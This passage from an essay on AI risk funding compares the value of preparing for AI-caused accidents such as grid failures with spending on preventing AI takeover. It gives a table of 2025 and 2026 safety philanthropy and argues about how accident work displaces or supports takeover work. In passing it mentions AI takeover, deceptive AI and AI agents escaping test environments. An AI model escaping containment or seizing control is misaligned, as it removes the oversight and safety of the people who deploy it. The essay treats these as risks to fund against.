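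The two sets of inputs differ most on how well preparation would work. The poll implies that spending $30 million would remove 40 per cent of the long-term damage from a worldwide loss of industry, while Sandberg's estimate is 3 per cent. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of a 14-point setback, preparation would therefore save 0.56 points on the poll's figure and 0.04 on Sandberg's. To do as much good, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower a 10 per cent chance of takeover to 9.44 per cent or 9.96 per cent respectively. The larger reduction would be an extraordinary result for $30 million, though a very good project might achieve the smaller one.

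### Where the money goes now

AI safety is much less neglected than it was when these comparisons were written. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors, gives far higher figures for philanthropy alone.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
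|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All 13 funders listed | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

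The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, some of the 2026 figures are targets, and Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Even so, donors may now be spending more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley budgeted for AI. Under Denkenberger and colleagues' assumption about diminishing returns, doubling the total already spent on AI safety would halve the value of the next dollar. Higher spending therefore strengthens the case for putting some money into preparation, unless faster progress in AI has raised the risk enough to offset the lower returns.

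Manifund doesn't separate work on accidents from work on takeover, and most alignment research would count as both. Only a few of the programmes it lists specifically target failures that could cause a setback. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another for security problems, such as AI agents escaping from test environments. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others have offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many interacting agents. Together these programmes offer at most $30 million, less than 2 per cent of the expected total for 2026. Power companies and governments also spend large sums on keeping vital services running, but little of that is likely to be for failures of advanced AI.

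### Whether accident work takes effort from takeover

People who worry most about takeover might see accident work as a distraction. The field has few experienced researchers, and a government that has passed a law on AI in power stations may think it has done enough about AI. Preventing small accidents could also make a ban on dangerous AI less likely, if the argument for accident leveraging is right.

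How much this matters depends on how much takeover prevention the accident work displaces. In the first example, where both disasters have a 10 per cent chance and money removes the same share of either risk, accident work still helps the long-term future if each dollar spent on it takes less than 14 cents away from preventing takeover. If only present lives count, the limit is 50 cents. A researcher who gives up work on deceptive AI to study power grids would exceed both limits. A grid engineer who writes a plan for manual control would probably never have worked on alignment, so the plan displaces almost no takeover prevention.

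Accident work might also attract support that takeover work can't get alone. Some people in AI safety argue that governments already go to great lengths to prevent terrorist attacks that kill a few thousand people, so a believable account of how AI could kill 1 per cent of humanity should alarm them enough to act. The resulting institutions and research budgets could also be used to prevent takeover. Accidents are easier to explain than takeover because people have lived through blackouts and failed software updates.

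*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more selfish reason to act. Jackson, a RAND researcher, compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries build up the benefits of AI and lose some of them to accidents and misuse. A country that handles repeated accidents well could end up ahead of the one that first built the most advanced AI. This argument might persuade officials who would never slow down for safety, but it also gives them a reason to deploy AI faster once they feel prepared. That would be dangerous if they had prepared for blackouts but done nothing about AI takeover.

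Campaigners may also be able to persuade the public to care about the worst outcomes. Shulman and Thornley report that in the survey of British attitudes mentioned earlier, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Survey answers don't always lead to votes or donations, but these suggest that campaigners needn't present takeover as an ordinary accident to get people to listen.

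The best choice therefore depends partly on who is choosing. Alignment researchers and the donors who fund them should mostly keep focusing on AI takeover, and favour methods that also prevent blunders. Utilities and their regulators can do little about takeover, but they decide how much of the grid an AI controls and whether staff can run the grid by hand. For donors with no special expertise, $30 million to $50 million for emergency radio and food planning looks like a good early purchase, since it would cost less than 3 per cent of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.
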